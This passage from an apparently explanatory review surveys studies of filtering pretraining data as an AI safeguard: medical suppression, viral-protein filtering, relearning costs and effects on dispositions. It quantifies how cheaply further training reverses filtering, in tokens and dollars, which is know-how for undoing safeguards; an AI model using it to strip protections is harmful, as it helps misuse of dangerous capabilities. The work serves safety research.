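|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then late unlearning | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

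Suppression during pretraining raised the number of tokens needed more than twentyfold compared with document filtering alone. It had little effect on general text. The damage to retained knowledge was clearer on questions, especially in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but it was smaller there than with token filtering or late unlearning.

The model whose medical knowledge was suppressed during pretraining was harder to teach medicine than the one that had merely seen less of it, so the contrast between missing and suppressed knowledge is not a simple one. The suppressed model's worse starting point does not fully explain the difference, because late unlearning did even more damage to answers on medical questions, yet about 150,000 tokens restored that model's predictions of medical text. Suppression during pretraining seems to have made the model slower to learn one subject, a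 local loss of plasticity. Glarou and Jaggi do not know what changed inside the model to cause it.

Suppression did not have to begin early. With the same number of suppression steps, starting after 60% of pretraining raised the tokens needed to 16 times the figure for filtering alone in models with 521 million parameters, compared with 13.5 times when suppression began at the outset. However, starting late harmed biology performance more, perhaps because the steps were closer together and left less ordinary training to repair the damage.

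The protection was still small in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the model's pretraining, and every model in the study eventually caught up with the unfiltered one on medical text. In longer runs, the suppressed model also lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions. Its advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from threefold at 113 million parameters to twentyfold at 1 billion, but each result comes from a single pretraining run.

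### Filtering in protein models

Protein language models learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them but hardly affected predictions of other proteins. The decline on viral proteins was greater in larger models.

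Further training on the kinds of protein left out of pretraining restored nearly all the lost performance within 1.4 billion tokens, compared with about 315 billion in pretraining. The computing cost rose with model size but stayed below $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard.

The results of Maiwald and colleagues conflict less with those of O'Brien and colleagues than they seem to. The O'Brien team compared filtering with other safeguards, while the Maiwald team judged it by the absolute cost of reversing it and did not test late unlearning. Filtering can be much harder to reverse than unlearning and still be cheap to reverse. The Maiwald team estimates that one of the long training runs in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100. Reversing filtering depends on access to the data as well, and most relevant protein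 sequences are public, but other dangerous knowledge may not be.

### Does slow relearning show a loss of plasticity?

It would be easy to read the resistance of filtered models as a sign that finished models are rigid. But a model may be slow to acquire missing knowledge simply because there is a lot to learn. Roughly,

training needed = size of the gap ÷ improvement per token.

Maiwald and colleagues found that their larger protein models improved faster with each step of further training, but took longer to recover because filtering had left them further behind. Suppose filtering leaves a small model with a gap of 0.1, and each million tokens of further training closes it by 0.001. The model needs 100 million tokens to recover. A larger model with a gap of 0.4 that learns twice as fast needs 200 million.

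The small amount of data needed to catch up is also evidence against rigidity. For the largest models that Glarou and Jaggi trained, the document filter removed text equivalent to about 4 billion tokens of pretraining. The filtered model caught up in medical prediction after training on 100,000 tokens. This comparison makes late training look more efficient than it is, because the 100,000 tokens came from the same source as the test and the filtered model already knew some medicine. Even so, a rigid model should not have caught up with so little data.

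Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical text was about ten times less effective when it began after 40% of pretraining than when it ran throughout. This doesn't show that early exposure has a special effect, because the models filtered later had also seen far more medical text. Testing for such an effect would require comparing them with a model that saw the same amount of medical text only at the end of pretraining.

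None of these studies compared how quickly early and late checkpoints learn the removed text, so they did not measure plasticity. Their results show that recovering stored knowledge is easier than learning missing knowledge, which would be true even if plasticity never declined.

### Why dispositions may be different

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that their results carry over to dispositions, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. A filter can remove most precise scientific facts because they appear in a small share of documents, but a model doesn't need such facts to have these dispositions. A filter could remove every story about a deceitful AI and still leave many descriptions of deceitful people in novels, news reports and history books.

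Some evidence supports this distinction. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined filtering with the kinds of safety data that Sam and colleagues also used, and the combination cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. But O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of a filtered model from that project and found that they did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models.

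Filtering can also leave a model less able to recognise bad behaviour. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers added posts from the forum 4chan to clean web text. Base models trained on a larger share of these posts were more toxic, but after the researchers steered the models' internal activity away from toxicity, those that had seen more of the posts were less toxic. Sam and colleagues' model trained only on safe text had a similar weakness.

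Filtering out medical text had a different result. After the same refusal training, Rathi and Radford's model without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary requests. They suggest that the filtered model only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. That shortcut doesn't work for toxic text, which mostly uses familiar words. Small models trained with token filtering were also worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to allow questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

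Rathi and Radford nevertheless expect filtering to help against misalignment too. So far, Tice and colleagues have found that adding examples of good behaviour works better than filtering out discussion of bad AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

Current practice does not always follow this evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering out sexual content and unnecessary personal data, followed by separate safety training. It leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Such filters could target the kind of specialised knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues removed.
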